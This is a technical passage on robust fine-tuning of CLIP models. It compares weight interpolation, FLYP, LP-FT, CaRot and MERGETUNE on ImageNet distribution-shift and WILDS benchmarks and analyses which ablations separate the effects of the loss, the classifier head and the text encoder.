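ImageNet accuracy and the shifted average both rise as α increases to about 0.4, and both fall beyond 0.7. Between those values, ImageNet accuracy gains another 2.1 points while the shifted average loses 2.9. Every α tested from 0.5 to 0.95 beats the fully fine-tuned model on both measures.

The best α also depends on the test set. It is 0.7 for ImageNetV2, a near-copy of ImageNet, and between 0.2 and 0.3 for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

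### Choosing alpha

Testing another α requires no retraining, so a researcher could easily try twenty values and report the one with the best OOD score. That would turn the OOD test sets into tuning data, and someone without such data could not expect to reach the same score. For the "optimal α" rows in their tables, Wortsman and colleagues also pick the best α separately for each column. No single model achieved both the 82.6% on ImageNet and the 63.5% on the shifted sets in their ViT-B/16 row.

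Goyal and colleagues avoided this by testing ten values of α and keeping the one with the best ID validation accuracy. This rule is fair, but it tends to pick a larger α than is best for shifted data. On the curve above, it would lose 2 to 4 points of OOD accuracy compared with α = 0.4.

The rule is also imprecise. In Wortsman and colleagues' full results, α = 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 all score 82.6% on ImageNet but average 61.4%, 60.6% and 59.8% on the shifted datasets. Models that tie on ID data can therefore differ by 1.6 points OOD, which is about as large as the differences between fine-tuning methods after interpolation.

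Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing else is known. For the two CLIP models they examined most closely, this value came within half a point of the best average accuracy on the shifted test sets. The recommendation rests partly on results from these same sets, so it is not fully independent of the test data. Using α = 0.5 can also lower ID accuracy. On ALIGN, it raised the shifted average by 3.4 points but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.9.

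### The ImageNet results

With α chosen on ID validation data, Goyal and colleagues' ViT-B/16 results change as follows:

| Method | ImageNet, before (%) | ImageNet, after (%) | Shifted mean, before (%) | Shifted mean, after (%) | OOD gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.9 | 80.0 | 57.2 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.4 | 82.5 | 54.8 | 61.3 | 6.5 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 82.2 | 57.9 | 61.4 | 3.5 |
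| LP-FT | 81.8 | 82.1 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 1.3 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 82.9 | 60.2 | 63.2 | 3.0 |

The L2-SP figure of 61.4% comes from the paper's breakdown by test set. The main results table gives 58.9%, which is probably a copying error because it is L2-SP's score on ObjectNet alone.

Averaging with the pretrained weights cuts FLYP's OOD lead over standard fine-tuning from 5.4 points to 1.9, and its ID lead from 1.2 to 0.4. Averaging therefore gives standard fine-tuning most of FLYP's benefit on shifted images without changing the training loss.

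Interpolation moves FLYP from 0.3 points behind LP-FT to 1.4 points ahead. LP-FT was better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch without interpolation, but FLYP leads on all five sets with it. The advice to choose LP-FT for drawings and paintings therefore applies only without interpolation.

Interpolated FLYP also improves on the zero-shot model more broadly. Before interpolation, its average lead came entirely from ImageNetV2. Afterwards, it beats the zero-shot model by an average of 2.7 points across the other four sets, although it still trails by 1.7 points on ImageNet-R.

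Goyal and colleagues also compared the methods' full curves of OOD against ID accuracy as α varies. On ImageNet, FLYP's curve lies above and to the right of every other method's, so FLYP has higher OOD accuracy at any given ID accuracy. This is better evidence for FLYP than the 1.9-point lead because it does not depend on the α selected using validation data.

### The re-run

Oh and colleagues also interpolated the models from their re-run. Their results for ViT-B/16, on the same five shifted sets, were:

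| Method | ImageNet, before (%) | ImageNet, after (%) | Shifted mean, before (%) | Shifted mean, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.53 | 81.96 | 57.50 | 62.36 |
| LP-FT | 82.47 | 82.63 | 59.92 | 61.63 |
| FLYP | 82.69 | 82.53 | 59.40 | 63.42 |
| CaRot | 83.13 | 82.36 | 62.55 | 63.81 |

Interpolation again shrinks FLYP's lead over standard fine-tuning, from 1.9 points to 1.1, and again moves FLYP from behind LP-FT to 1.8 points ahead of it. CaRot, which adds two terms to FLYP's loss, beats FLYP by 3.2 points before interpolation but by only 0.4 after.

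The two experiments' estimates of this lead are much closer with interpolation (1.9 and 1.1 points) than without it (5.4 and 1.9), probably because averaging reverses much of the harm that a high learning rate does to the baseline. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging removed the ID–OOD trade-off even at a learning rate that otherwise made standard fine-tuning much less robust.

About half of the remaining gain comes from ImageNet-A in both experiments. On the other four sets, interpolated FLYP beats interpolated standard fine-tuning by an average of 1.0 point in the original experiment and 0.6 in the re-run.

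It is unclear how Oh and colleagues chose α. They say they picked the value with the lowest calibration error on ImageNet, meaning the smallest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. But their interpolated FLYP model has a calibration error of 0.077, compared with 0.064 for the fine-tuned model and 0.057 for the zero-shot one, so either of those would have been a better choice by that rule. Because they may have used a different rule, the original experiment is the stricter test of interpolation.

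### How the choice of alpha changes rankings

A table of robust fine-tuning methods often has one row for each method, which hides the trade-off along the curve. In Morelli and colleagues' comparison, for example, WiSE-FT averages 64.4% on the four shifted sets other than ObjectNet and FLYP averages 60.6%. FLYP looks much worse, but only the WiSE-FT row includes interpolation. The next table puts interpolated models on the same four sets:

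| Interpolated model | Choice of α | ImageNet (%) | Mean of four shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues | 0.4 | 80.5 | 64.9 |
| Standard fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues | 0.5 | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Standard fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues | 0.65 | 82.6 | 62.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning, Goyal and colleagues | best ID validation | 82.5 | 61.9 |
| FLYP, Goyal and colleagues | best ID validation | 82.9 | 63.7 |
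| Standard fine-tuning, Oh and colleagues | unclear | 82.0 | 63.7 |
| FLYP, Oh and colleagues | unclear | 82.5 | 64.8 |

WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 beats Goyal and colleagues' interpolated FLYP by 0.7 points on the shifted sets but is 1.2 points worse on ImageNet. At α = 0.65, where its ImageNet accuracy is within 0.3 points of FLYP's, it is 0.9 points worse on the shifted sets. Both rankings are valid, but only the second compares the training methods at similar ImageNet accuracy.

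Oh and colleagues' interpolated FLYP model beats WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 on both measures. The evidence therefore favours FLYP over standard fine-tuning when both are interpolated, though someone who cares only about shifted images could get nearly the same accuracy from standard fine-tuning with a smaller α.

### Wildlife-camera and satellite images

Interpolation helped much less in Goyal and colleagues' experiments on the WILDS datasets. On iWildCam, it raised FLYP from 52.2 to 52.5 on familiar cameras and from 35.6 to 37.1 on new ones. Each score on new cameras has a margin of 1.2. LP-FT gained 1.0 point on new cameras, while standard fine-tuning and L2-SP did not change. On FMoW, none of the methods improved.

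One obvious reason is that the pretrained model is weak on the WILDS tasks. On ImageNet's shifted sets, zero-shot CLIP is more accurate than the standard fine-tuned model, so moving back towards it makes sense. On both WILDS datasets, it is far less accurate than the fine-tuned model, especially on ID data, so ID validation will tend to favour an α close to 1.

A smaller test on ImageNet supports the same conclusion. When Goyal and colleagues built the zero-shot head from one template instead of 80, the zero-shot model became slightly less accurate. FLYP's accuracy without interpolation did not change, but interpolated accuracy fell a little for every method.

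Averaging can still produce a large gain when the zero-shot model is weak. The ViT-L/14 rows below are from Wortsman and colleagues, who used standard fine-tuning and images of 336 × 336 pixels. The ViT-B/16 rows are from Morelli and colleagues. The iWildCam scores are macro F1, and the FMoW scores are percentages.

| Model | Weights | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
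| ViT-L/14 | zero-shot | 15.1 | 15.5 | 28.0 | 23.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | fine-tuned | 52.1 | 39.9 | 73.3 | 46.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | α = 0.5 | 55.8 | 46.1 | 73.0 | 49.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | best α | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |

Interpolation improved the large model by 6.2 points on new cameras and 3.5 points in FMoW's worst region, even though the model's zero-shot scores were also poor. For ViT-B/16, α = 0.5 was too small, and the best values were 0.8 on iWildCam and 0.9 on FMoW. Morelli and colleagues took their fine-tuned baseline from another paper, so the size of their gain from interpolation is unknown.

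A low zero-shot score doesn't necessarily mean that the image encoder is bad, which may explain the large model's gain. With ViT-B/16, Goyal and colleagues' linear probe on the frozen pretrained encoder reached 31.1 on new cameras, almost three times the zero-shot score. Much of the weakness must therefore lie in the zero-shot head, and averaging the encoder could still help. Averaging only the encoder and then retraining the head would test this.

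With interpolation and the same large image encoder, FLYP scored 46.0 on iWildCam's new cameras and Wortsman and colleagues' standard fine-tuning scored 46.1. FLYP scored 4.1 points higher on familiar cameras. The two groups used different training settings, but this comparison gives no sign that the contrastive loss helped on new cameras.

### What happens to the representations

Interpolation undoes much of the change that standard fine-tuning makes to CLIP's image vectors. Morelli and colleagues measured this change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of images relative to one another. A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. Standard fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered CKA with the pretrained model to 0.40, and interpolation raised it to 0.83.

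Averaging the two models' outputs does not have the same effect as averaging their weights. When Morelli and colleagues averaged the image vectors from the pretrained and fine-tuned models, similarity to the pretrained model was only 0.67.

Individual features recover less completely. In a sparse autoencoder trained on the pretrained model's image vectors, 19% of the original features survived fine-tuning and 43% survived after interpolation. A model can therefore recover the broad arrangement of its image vectors while still using many features different from the original ones.

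These measurements cover only standard fine-tuning, so they do not show how far FLYP moves CLIP's representations or whether interpolation restores them to the same degree. They also do not establish that the restored similarity causes the better OOD accuracy, although the two changes are consistent with each other.

### Newer ways of merging the two models

Some recent methods try to improve on a plain average. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, argue that the pretrained and fine-tuned weights may be too far apart for averaging to work reliably. Their method trains the fine-tuned model further, looking for new weights $w$ that connect well to both. With $\hat w_1$ for the pretrained weights, $\hat w_2$ for the fine-tuned weights and $L$ for the classification loss, it minimises

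$$L(w) + \lambda\,\lVert w-\hat w_1\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L(\hat w_2 + a(w-\hat w_2))\big]$$

The last term is the average loss along the line between the new model and the fine-tuned one, which the method estimates from a few evenly spaced values of $a$. Estimating the average loss along the line to the pretrained model would require CLIP's private training data, so the method uses the squared distance in the middle term instead. This substitution assumes that the pretrained model is near a minimum of its own loss and that this loss curves equally in all directions.

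Wang and colleagues tested this on standard fine-tuning of ViT-B/16, with the same five shifted sets:

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Shifted mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.31 | 53.70 |
| Plain weight average | 82.51 | 60.64 |
| TIES | 82.27 | 60.33 |
| DARE | 81.09 | 53.38 |
| MERGETUNE | 82.26 | 62.29 |
| MERGETUNE with interpolation | 82.18 | 62.90 |

TIES and DARE, two more elaborate merging formulas that need no training, do no better than a plain average. MERGETUNE scores 1.7 points higher than the plain average on the shifted sets but 0.25 points lower on ImageNet. Changing α in the plain average could produce most of this difference. Wortsman and colleagues' fine-tuned model had almost identical scores to the one used here, and their plain averages at α = 0.55 and 0.60 reached 82.1% and 82.4% on ImageNet, with shifted means of 62.6% and 61.9%. MERGETUNE falls between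 these two averages on both measures.

With further interpolation, MERGETUNE does better than that curve by roughly half a point on the four sets other than ObjectNet. It averages 64.4% on those sets, compared with 63.7% and 64.8% for the two interpolated FLYP models, which are both more accurate on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues did not apply MERGETUNE to FLYP, so it is unknown whether the two would combine well.

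## Do the gains come from the loss, the head or the text encoder?

On images from wildlife cameras seen in training, FLYP's gain over standard fine-tuning seems to come about equally from the contrastive loss and from training the text encoder. Both methods start from the same class vectors, so the head's starting point cannot explain the gain. LP-FT may do about as well as FLYP on ImageNet's shifted test sets because it starts with a better head. For unfamiliar images in general, the published controls are too noisy, or reported in too little detail, to separate the causes.

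### How a poor head can distort the encoder

Kumar and colleagues base LP-FT on an argument about how the head and the encoder change together. By this argument, a badly fitted head can damage the encoder's features without sending large early gradients into it, even at an arbitrarily small learning rate.

They prove it for a simple linear model. The encoder is a matrix B that turns an input x into features Bx, the head is a vector v, and the prediction is $v^\top Bx$. For a training example with the correct answer y and squared error, the gradient with respect to the encoder is

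$$\nabla_B = 2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\,v\,x^\top$$

If an input u is orthogonal to every training input x, then $x^\top u = 0$, so no update changes its features Bu. Training does change the features of inputs that resemble the training data. The head adapts to those changed features, so it no longer suits the unchanged features of inputs like u.

For example, suppose an input has two coordinates and the correct answer is their sum. The encoder computes a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and pretraining has already found the ideal values, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The head multiplies this feature by $v$, which should also be 1. Every training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 1.

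If the head starts at v = 0, training changes v and $b_1$ but never $b_2$. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its initial value of −1. Training stops when $v b_1 = 1$, which gives $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The model is then right on (1, 0), but it predicts 0.79 for (0, 1) instead of 1. Linear probing keeps $b_1$ at 1 and finds v = 1, which is right for both inputs. Fine-tuning from that solution changes nothing, since the loss is already zero.

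The encoder's first gradient in this example is zero because it is proportional to $v$, which starts at zero. The damage comes from the link between the head and the encoder. In the full model, the matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$ stays constant during training with very small steps, so a large change in the head forces the encoder to change too.

Kumar and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the OOD error at every moment t of training:

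$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

Here φ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one, and ε how far the pretrained features are from ideal. The number of features is k, and $w_\star$ is the ideal predictor. The angle θ compares the directions that the features use with those missing from the training data, and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much the OOD data vary in their least variable direction. A worse starting head raises the bound, even if training stops early. If the pretrained features are poor, ε is large and the bound is uninformative.

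### Evidence from real networks

Kumar and colleagues checked the argument by measuring how far fine-tuning moved each image's features. On Living-17, a dataset of 17 animal categories, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with a randomly initialized head moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images, while LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. With CLIP's ResNet-50 on DomainNet, where the training images are sketches, LP-FT moved the features about a thousand times less than fine-tuning.

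ID features moved more than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons, as the theory predicts. The exception was fine-tuning on satellite images.

A more direct test of the head's role changed only its learning rate. On Living-17, setting this to ten times the encoder's raised OOD accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%. LP-FT reached 82.6%, so the higher learning rate achieved a bit more than half of LP-FT's gain.

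These baselines started from random heads, though Kumar and colleagues suggest the zero-shot head as an alternative for CLIP.

### How much the head explains

On ImageNet's shifted sets, the results fit the head explanation quite well. Without interpolation, LP-FT matches FLYP there, although LP-FT uses cross-entropy and doesn't train the text encoder. Evidently, the contrastive loss isn't necessary to reach that accuracy.

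Standard fine-tuning scores 5.4 points lower than FLYP, even though it is initialized with a zero-shot head. That head is a much better starting point than random weights, but on ImageNet it is 11.6 points less accurate than a linear probe.

For a classifier with cross-entropy, the gradient that reaches an image's vector z is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,h_c$$

where $h_c$ is the head's vector for class c, $p_c$ is the predicted probability, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. An image whose correct class already has a probability of 95% contributes a factor of −0.05 for that class, compared with −0.5 at a probability of 50%. A well-fitted head therefore gives the encoder less reason to change. AdamW's rescaling of gradients weakens this effect, though.

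The WILDS results fit less well. On iWildCam, the linear probe is far better than the zero-shot head, so starting from the probe should help a great deal. But LP-FT scores only 1.6 points more than standard fine-tuning on familiar cameras and 0.3 points less on new ones. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' theory if CLIP's features are poor for camera-trap images, since the theory predicts a benefit only when the features are good.

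With the larger ViT-L/14, a better head is not enough to match FLYP. In Oh and colleagues' re-run, FLYP beat both cross-entropy methods by more than 5 points on the shifted sets.

FLYP and standard fine-tuning start from the same class vectors, so FLYP's lead must come from training. The shared text encoder could contribute to it, because it keeps the class vectors from changing independently.

### The main controls

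Goyal and colleagues tested several variants of FLYP to find the cause of its gains. FLYP-CE trains both encoders and uses the prompt vectors as the head, but replaces the contrastive loss with cross-entropy. Another variant keeps the contrastive loss but freezes the text encoder. A third adds cross-entropy to FLYP's loss with equal weight.

The table shows each method's score minus FLYP's, in points. The two baselines are compared without interpolation. "Lower curve" means the paper gives only a plot for ImageNet, in which the variant does worse than FLYP as the interpolation coefficient varies.

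| Method | Loss | Class vectors | Trained encoders | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | contrastive | from the text encoder | image and text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FLYP-CE | cross-entropy | from the text encoder | image and text | −2.0 | −0.6 | much lower curve |
| Frozen text encoder | contrastive | fixed at zero-shot values | image | −2.5 | −1.3 | lower curve |
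| Standard fine-tuning | cross-entropy | start at zero-shot values, then change freely | image | −4.1 | −0.6 | −1.2 ID, −5.4 OOD |
| LP-FT | cross-entropy | start from a linear probe, then change freely | image | −2.5 | −0.9 | −0.8 ID, +0.3 OOD |
| FLYP plus cross-entropy | both | not fully specified | image and text | −2.6 | −0.5 | lower curve |
| Missing control | cross-entropy | fixed at zero-shot values | image | no result | no result | no result |

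On familiar wildlife cameras, FLYP beats standard fine-tuning by 4.1 points. About 2.1 of those points come from training the text encoder with cross-entropy, as FLYP-CE does, and the other 2.0 come from switching to the contrastive loss.

The variant with a frozen text encoder supports a similar conclusion. It scores about 1.6 points higher than standard fine-tuning, and training the text encoder adds another 2.5. Both estimates assume that Goyal and colleagues measured these differences from FLYP's main score of 52.2, but they also report a score of 53.0 elsewhere and don't say which they used.

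The ID differences are probably real. FLYP's ID score has a margin of 0.6, so a difference between two such scores would have a margin of about 0.8. On new cameras (OOD), FLYP's margin is 1.2, so a difference would have a margin of about 1.7. None of the OOD differences on iWildCam is that large, so these results cannot show which part of FLYP helps on new cameras.

The controls have no published scores on ImageNet, where the OOD gain is largest. The plots support the claim that FLYP does better than either variant, but they don't show how much of the 5.4-point gain comes from each part.

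### What FLYP-CE changes besides the name of the loss

The image-to-text half of the contrastive loss is already nearly cross-entropy, so replacing the whole loss with cross-entropy makes a few narrower changes at once.

It removes the text-to-image half, and it compares each image with every class instead of only those in the batch.

Switching to cross-entropy also removes the weighting by class frequency. That weighting should make FLYP less likely to predict common classes, and its absence could explain some or all of the 2 points that FLYP-CE loses on iWildCam. If so, adding each class's log frequency to its score during training would give cross-entropy the same benefit without a contrastive loss.

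Class frequency probably doesn't explain the gains on ImageNet, because most of its classes have similar numbers of images. The text-to-image half of the loss and the smaller set of wrong classes are better candidates.

### Why masking collisions may have hurt

On the two-class PatchCamelyon dataset, masking class collisions lowered FLYP's accuracy by 1.3 points, from 90.3% to about 89.0%, which is level with standard fine-tuning and LP-FT. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning loss should match the pretraining loss exactly, even when a change looks like an obvious improvement.

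There is another explanation. In a balanced batch of 256 images, the 128 copies of each prompt normally cancel out in the image-to-text half, leaving the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. Masking removes the extra copies of the correct prompt but leaves all 128 copies of the wrong one. Write $s_y$ for the score of the correct class and $s_o$ for the other. The masked term is then

$$\ell = -s_y + \log\left(e^{s_y} + 128\,e^{s_o}\right)$$

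This amounts to adding about 4.9 to the wrong class's score. Suppose the correct class leads by 3. Ordinary cross-entropy gives it a probability of 95%, so the gradient on its score is only −0.05. The masked loss gives it a probability of 14% and a gradient of −0.86. The gradient therefore stays large on images that the model already classifies confidently, which could encourage overfitting.

In the text-to-image half of the loss, masking also stops images of the same class from competing for their shared prompt, so the loss no longer pushes them all to match that prompt equally well.

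The experiment therefore shows that this correction doesn't help. It is weak evidence that matching pretraining matters, especially since collisions themselves depart from pretraining, where most captions in a batch describe different things. It also covers only one dataset, and the masked score has no published margin.

### A loss that allows several correct matches

Kim and colleagues (2024) report a seemingly opposite result with R-Adapter, which freezes CLIP's original weights and trains small added layers in both encoders. Their loss does allow several correct matches per batch. If a batch contains three prompts for an image's class, each gets a target probability of one third, apart from a small amount of optional smoothing.

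With ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, this loss beat the ordinary single-match contrastive loss by 0.9 points ID and 0.2 points OOD. But it also adds a margin of 0.05 to the cosine of every wrong pair, so the model has to score right matches further above wrong ones. In a related test, removing the margin lowered ID accuracy from 77.7% to 77.1% and OOD accuracy from 54.3% to 54.0%. The margin could therefore account for most of the gain.

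Another of their tests kept the margin but allowed only one correct match, and OOD accuracy fell 7.3 points to 47.0%. This drop is weak evidence of how much ordinary collisions hurt accuracy, because the margin makes collisions much worse than they are in FLYP. The margin also applies to prompts of the correct class that belong to other images. At their temperature of 0.01, it adds 5 to each of those scores, which makes each such prompt count about 148 times as much in the denominator.

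This doesn't contradict the masking result, because masking ignores the other prompts of the correct class, while R-Adapter's loss counts them as correct. PatchCamelyon has only one prompt per class, so R-Adapter's loss there would be the same as FLYP's original loss, apart from the margin and smoothing.

### Mixing the losses

If the contrastive loss and cross-entropy taught the model different useful things, using both might be better than using either. Goyal and colleagues found that it usually was not:

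| Loss | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID (%) | FMoW OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 53.0 | 38.1 | 68.6 | 40.8 |
| FLYP plus cross-entropy | 50.4 | 37.6 | 69.0 | 39.5 |
| FLYP plus 10 × cross-entropy | 48.0 | 35.4 | 68.5 | 39.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 48.0 | 34.8 | 68.5 | 39.5 |

On iWildCam, the scores move steadily towards those of standard fine-tuning as the weight on cross-entropy grows. This trend is less likely to be noise than a single low score would be. On FMoW, the equal mixture has the best ID score by about half a point, although according to the table's caption, adding cross-entropy lowers both ID and OOD performance.

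The result is hard to interpret because Goyal and colleagues don't say which head the added cross-entropy uses. If it uses a separate linear head, the mixture changes the head as well as the loss. The image encoder then has to work with two sets of class vectors, only one of which comes from the text encoder.

### Templates and batch size

Random variation in the prompts does not explain the gains, since FLYP without interpolation did as well on ImageNet with one template as with 80. This also means that someone with a new dataset does not need to write dozens of templates.

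Halving the batch size on ImageNet lowers OOD accuracy by 1 point, possibly because FLYP benefits from comparing each image with more wrong classes. A batch of 256 contains about 226 distinct classes on average, compared with about 401 in a batch of 512.

Halving the batch size also doubles the number of updates per epoch. At the same learning rate, this could move the weights further from their pretrained values and lower OOD accuracy, whichever loss is used. Halving the batch size for standard fine-tuning too would help separate these explanations.

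### An independent test of FLYP-CE

*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) compared FLYP, FLYP-CE and standard fine-tuning on ten datasets. On ImageNet with ViT-B/32, FLYP and FLYP-CE scored almost the same, at 82.26% and 82.18%.

These scores measure something different from Goyal and colleagues' scores, because Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the trained classifier after fine-tuning and fitted a new linear one to the image encoder's outputs. They found that the two losses produce similarly useful image encoders. The scores don't measure how well the image vectors match the trained prompt vectors, which determines FLYP's predictions.

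They repeated the ImageNet comparison with four CLIP models and FLAVA, another image-text model. Because standard fine-tuning also starts from the zero-shot head, one can split FLYP's gain into two steps:

| Model | Standard fine-tuning (%) | FLYP-CE (%) | FLYP (%) | Gain from the text encoder (points) | Gain from the loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 78.39 | 78.42 | 78.64 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
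| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 82.02 | 82.18 | 82.26 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.21 | 85.38 | 85.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.88 | 87.96 | 88.01 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| FLAVA ViT-B/16 | 81.18 | 81.54 | 81.79 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Each step adds an average of 0.16 points. The individual gains are tiny and have no published margins of error, but all ten are positive, and the two steps contribute equally, much as they do on iWildCam. The absolute scores are surprisingly high. FLYP with CLIP ViT-B/16 reaches 85.6% here, compared with about 82.6% in the two experiments described earlier. Something else in the set-up must differ, and the refitted classifier may be part of the difference.

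Among the other nine datasets, FLYP beat FLYP-CE by 2.7 points on textures and 1.3 on cars. The two methods differed by less than 0.3 points on each of the remaining seven, and FLYP-CE was slightly ahead on two of those.

Mukhoti and colleagues also measured how much each model forgot, by fitting linear classifiers for tasks that were not part of fine-tuning. FLYP-CE forgot less than FLYP in nine of ten cases with ViT-B/32. Averaged over the ten fine-tuning datasets, accuracy on the other tasks fell by 5.1 points with FLYP, 4.4 with standard fine-tuning, 3.9 with FLYP-CE and 2.6 with LP-FT. The contrastive loss therefore did not make the image encoder better at preserving these other abilities.

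These tests do not include ImageNet's shifted variants, so we don't know whether FLYP-CE would match FLYP on paintings or sketches, where the alignment between image and prompt vectors might matter more.

### Do learning rates explain the difference?

When Oh and colleagues re-ran FLYP, they used a third of the learning rate they used for standard fine-tuning, which could explain some of FLYP's 1.9-point OOD gain. But the two methods train different sets of weights, so using the same rate for both would not necessarily be fairer.

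Their ablation of CaRot makes the comparison four times, with and without the two terms that CaRot adds. One term keeps the directions in the image encoder's final projection at right angles, and the other, self-distillation, trains the model to match a running average of itself. In each row, the switch from cross-entropy to the contrastive loss also brings in the text encoder:

| Added terms | ID with cross-entropy (%) | ID with contrastive loss (%) | OOD with cross-entropy (%) | OOD with contrastive loss (%) |
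|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.53 | 82.69 | 57.50 | 59.40 |
| Right-angle term | 81.45 | 82.51 | 59.10 | 59.51 |
| Self-distillation | 82.18 | 83.03 | 60.73 | 62.28 |
| Both | 82.20 | 83.13 | 60.11 | 62.55 |

The ID gain is stable, between 0.9 and 1.2 points, while the OOD gain varies from 0.4 to 2.4. This makes it more likely that the ID gain is a general effect of FLYP's combination of loss and text encoder. The OOD gain depends much more on the rest of the training procedure.

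The released commands for FLYP-CE and FLYP on ImageNet use the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size. This keeps the comparison simple, but it may put FLYP-CE at a disadvantage if cross-entropy works better with other settings. Goyal and colleagues describe a search over settings for their main methods but do not say whether they ran a separate search for each control.

The evidence for the head has a similar weakness. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 for ordinary fine-tuning, but from 0.00001 to 0.0001 for the second stage of LP-FT, which also trained the encoder for five epochs instead of ten. The LP-FT encoder would probably have changed less even if both methods had started from the same head. They report that the comparison was not particularly sensitive to the learning rate, but they did not run the two methods over the same range.

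### The experiments that would separate the causes

The most useful missing control would train only the image encoder with cross-entropy, keeping the class vectors fixed at their zero-shot values. Comparing it with standard fine-tuning would show the effect of letting the head change. A comparison with the frozen-text version of FLYP would isolate the effect of the loss, since both would use the same fixed vectors and train the same encoder.

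Another test would be to train both encoders with only the image-to-text half of the contrastive loss. If this did as well as FLYP, the text-to-image half would be unnecessary, but if it did only as well as FLYP-CE, the text-to-image half would probably be the source of the gain. On iWildCam, the comparison should include cross-entropy weighted by class frequency, because the image-to-text half already weights classes this way.

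One could also adapt LP-FT to FLYP by first training the text encoder with the image encoder frozen, then training both. The class vectors would fit the training images before the image encoder began to change. If the head explanation is right, this should improve FLYP's OOD accuracy on ImageNet.

All of these tests would need a separate learning-rate search for each variant, and published scores with margins on each of the shifted sets.

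## Does matching the pretraining loss matter, or only staying close to the pretrained model?

Staying close to the pretrained model seems to matter more than matching its loss, at least on ImageNet's shifted test sets. Cross-entropy with a simple penalty on changes to the image vectors scores about 4 points higher than FLYP on these sets. FLYP gains about as much from an extra loss term that keeps its outputs near those of the pretrained model. The contrastive loss still does better than cross-entropy when neither has such a limit.

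### The two hypotheses

Goyal and colleagues suggest that FLYP works because its loss exactly matches the pretraining loss. In their controls, no single change accounted for all the gains. Masking class collisions, which departs from pretraining, slightly lowered accuracy. Citing earlier work by Goyal and others, they point to test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model using unlabelled test data, as another setting where tuning a model on its original training loss helps. The analogy is loose, since FLYP has labels and test-time adaptation does not. They describe the benefit as poorly understood.

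FLYP uses the same loss formula as pretraining, but with templates instead of web captions, much smaller batches, and data in which many images share a class. BASIC-L lost 7.8 points on the shifted sets after contrastive fine-tuning, even though the type of loss stayed the same.

The rival hypothesis is that fine-tuning hurts OOD accuracy because the model drifts from its pretrained state. If so, any effective limit on drift should help, whichever loss is used. Morelli and colleagues take this view and call drift in the image vectors a key reason that robustness falls.

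Results for L2-SP, the oldest constraint tested against FLYP, only partly support this hypothesis. L2-SP penalises changes to the weights. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, it raised the average accuracy of cross-entropy fine-tuning on the five shifted sets from 54.8% to 57.9%, a little over half of FLYP's gain. But penalising weight changes is a crude way to preserve a model's behaviour, because the size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much the outputs change.

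If matching the pretraining loss matters, cross-entropy should perform worse than the contrastive loss even with a good limit on drift from the pretrained model. If only staying close to that model matters, the two losses should perform equally well with such a limit.

### Changing the loss and the limit separately

The ablation of CaRot by Oh and colleagues comes closest to testing both at once. It includes runs with each loss, with and without self-distillation towards a moving average of the model. These are the mean accuracies on the five shifted sets for ViT-B/16:

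| Loss | No self-distillation (%) | Self-distillation (%) | Gain from self-distillation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.50 | 60.73 | 3.23 |
| Contrastive | 59.40 | 62.28 | 2.88 |
| Gain from the contrastive loss (points) | 1.90 | 1.55 | |

Adding self-distillation helps more than switching from cross-entropy to the contrastive loss. Cross-entropy with self-distillation beats plain FLYP by 1.3 points. But the contrastive loss keeps most of its advantage over cross-entropy when both use self-distillation, so the two benefits are nearly additive. If the contrastive loss helped only by limiting drift from the pretrained model, we would expect the benefits to overlap more.

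This is weaker evidence for the contrastive loss than it looks, because the contrastive runs also trained the text encoder and used a third of the learning rate. A lower learning rate itself limits drift from the pretrained model. The strength of self-distillation may also suit one loss better than the other. Oh and colleagues found that OOD accuracy levelled off at about 62.5% as they increased this strength with the contrastive loss, but they don't report the same sweep for cross-entropy.

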